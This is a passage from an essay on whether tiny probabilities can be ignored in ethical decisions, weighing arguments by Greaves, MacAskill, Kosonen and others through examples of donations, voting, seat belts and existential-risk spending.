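In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to a confusion about what benevolent people want. In their example, Evie has $1,000 to give and perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction with it. If she ignores that chance, they point out, she is applying the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities to her own contribution instead of to how the world will go. A purely benevolent person, they argue, wants the world to be better and doesn't mind who improves it.

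Greaves and colleagues show that caution about one's own contribution can also lead to a worse result for a group. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Someone who dislikes the thought of achieving nothing picks the safe project. If both do, they save four lives but cause the harm twice, whereas the two risky projects together would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues consider such caution a departure from pure benevolence, but they don't call it immoral.

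### Kosonen's doubts about her own proposal

Kosonen lists several problems with Collective Difference-Making. It is unclear whether the group includes children, animals, future generations or aliens. Someone who leaves any of them out can end up in an Each-We Dilemma with them. If she includes everybody, she may have to add up so many choices that she can never ignore anything.

What a person ought to do also depends on other people's choices that have no effect on hers. The invented numbers make this look perverse. A household that owns the only rocket on Earth may ignore its one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, but a household that is one of five million launching must launch, even though its chance of making the difference is about 150 times smaller.

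Nobody knows how many other people face tiny chances like their own. The proposal also leaves open whether these other people must act or only be able to, whether their choices must resemble the actor's, and what happens if they disagree about the probabilities.

Kosonen doesn't try to solve these problems, because she thinks the No Difference Argument fails either way. If people should judge by the group's chance of making a difference, Shivani can't ignore the risk from AI. If they shouldn't, discounting lets the asteroid hit, which is a reason to reject discounting. The first conclusion follows only if the group's chance is above the threshold. The second is less decisive, because a discounter can accept that result. But it is hard to accept, since he has to say that five million people acted correctly in letting everybody die to save $100 each.

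### Voting and seat belts

Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the country in expectation. A person who ignores chances below Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold must give this expected benefit no value. People often seem to act on small chances, but voting is poor evidence that they care about a 1 in 10 million chance, because many people vote out of duty or because they enjoy it.

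Seat belts are a clearer example, because hardly anyone enjoys wearing one. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill note that driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. If a seat belt removes a third of the risk, wearing one for the 500 miles adds about seven minutes to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left. On a one-mile drive it adds about a second, which is roughly how long it takes to put on.

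*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, so it is more like picking up a free lottery ticket than like giving up a lot for a tiny chance. That objection is fair, because Shivani would have to give up 2.5 lives.

The essay's explanation is that people choose a policy for all their journeys. A person has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a car crash at some time in her life. If seat belts remove a third of that risk, the policy of wearing one reduces her chance of dying in a crash by about 1 in 300, which is above all the thresholds. Monton and Nicholas Smith give much the same answer.

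Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, looking at a long series of moral decisions, would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If that preference about the whole series should guide each choice, they should choose the option with the highest expected value now.

But Shivani's own series of gifts is too short to reach Condorcet's threshold. If she gave $10,000 to AI safety every year for 50 years, her total chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 1 in 200 million. To reach the threshold, she would have to count about 69,000 gifts, nearly all of them from other people.

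*Some thoughts on fanaticism* allows a $10 gift to count if it is part of an effort by humanity to spend $1 trillion. A reader of the essay doubts that the case for judging policies instead of single acts extends this far. Someone who skips her seat belt today because the risk is small can use the same excuse tomorrow, so she has a practical reason to commit herself to wearing it. She has no comparable influence over what the rest of humanity does about extinction.

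The reader is right about why people make policies, but it is hard to accept that $1 billion from one billionaire might matter while the same sum from 100,000 donors achieves nothing that any of them should care about.

Pooling also needs limits. The essay gives the example of a researcher called Goofus, whose work has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and treats leaving him unfunded as acceptable. But if his grant were part of the trillion-dollar effort, the effort's overall chance of success would be above the threshold with or without him. Someone who pools therefore still has to ask what each part adds, which pooling was meant to make unnecessary.

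### Who could use the excuse

Greaves and MacAskill concede that an individual's chance of making a difference may be troublingly small, but they don't think society's is. How much money must be spent before the chance is large enough to count depends on the threshold below which probabilities are ignored. The next table assumes that effects grow in proportion to spending, at the rates Kosonen used for Shivani's gifts.

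| Danger | Spending needed to reach Monton's threshold | Condorcet's | Buffon's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5 cents | $690 million | $10 billion |
| Pandemics | $250 | Over $3 trillion | No amount |
| Asteroids | $165,000 | No amount | No amount |

"No amount" means that the whole risk is already below the threshold.

Under Monton's threshold, almost any donor to AI safety or pandemic prevention has a large enough chance of making a difference to count. Under either of the older thresholds, an ordinary donor can ignore all three. A funder with $1 billion for AI safety has a large enough chance under Condorcet's threshold but not under Buffon's, and that is only because Kosonen assumed a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the risk from AI is 1 per cent, $1 billion is enough to reach Buffon's threshold, and if it is Carlsmith's 5 per cent, $200 million is enough.

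Kosonen notes that some people may have a non-negligible chance of affecting these risks through their work, even if they have only a negligible chance of doing so through donations. A government's influence is even harder to call negligible. It can raise billions in taxes and pass laws that bind every AI company in the country, and it could launch all five million rockets with a single vote.

A private citizen might keep his $100 and leave asteroids to the government because his rocket has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world. He must then also ignore the one-in-ten-million chance that his vote will elect a government that would launch rockets.
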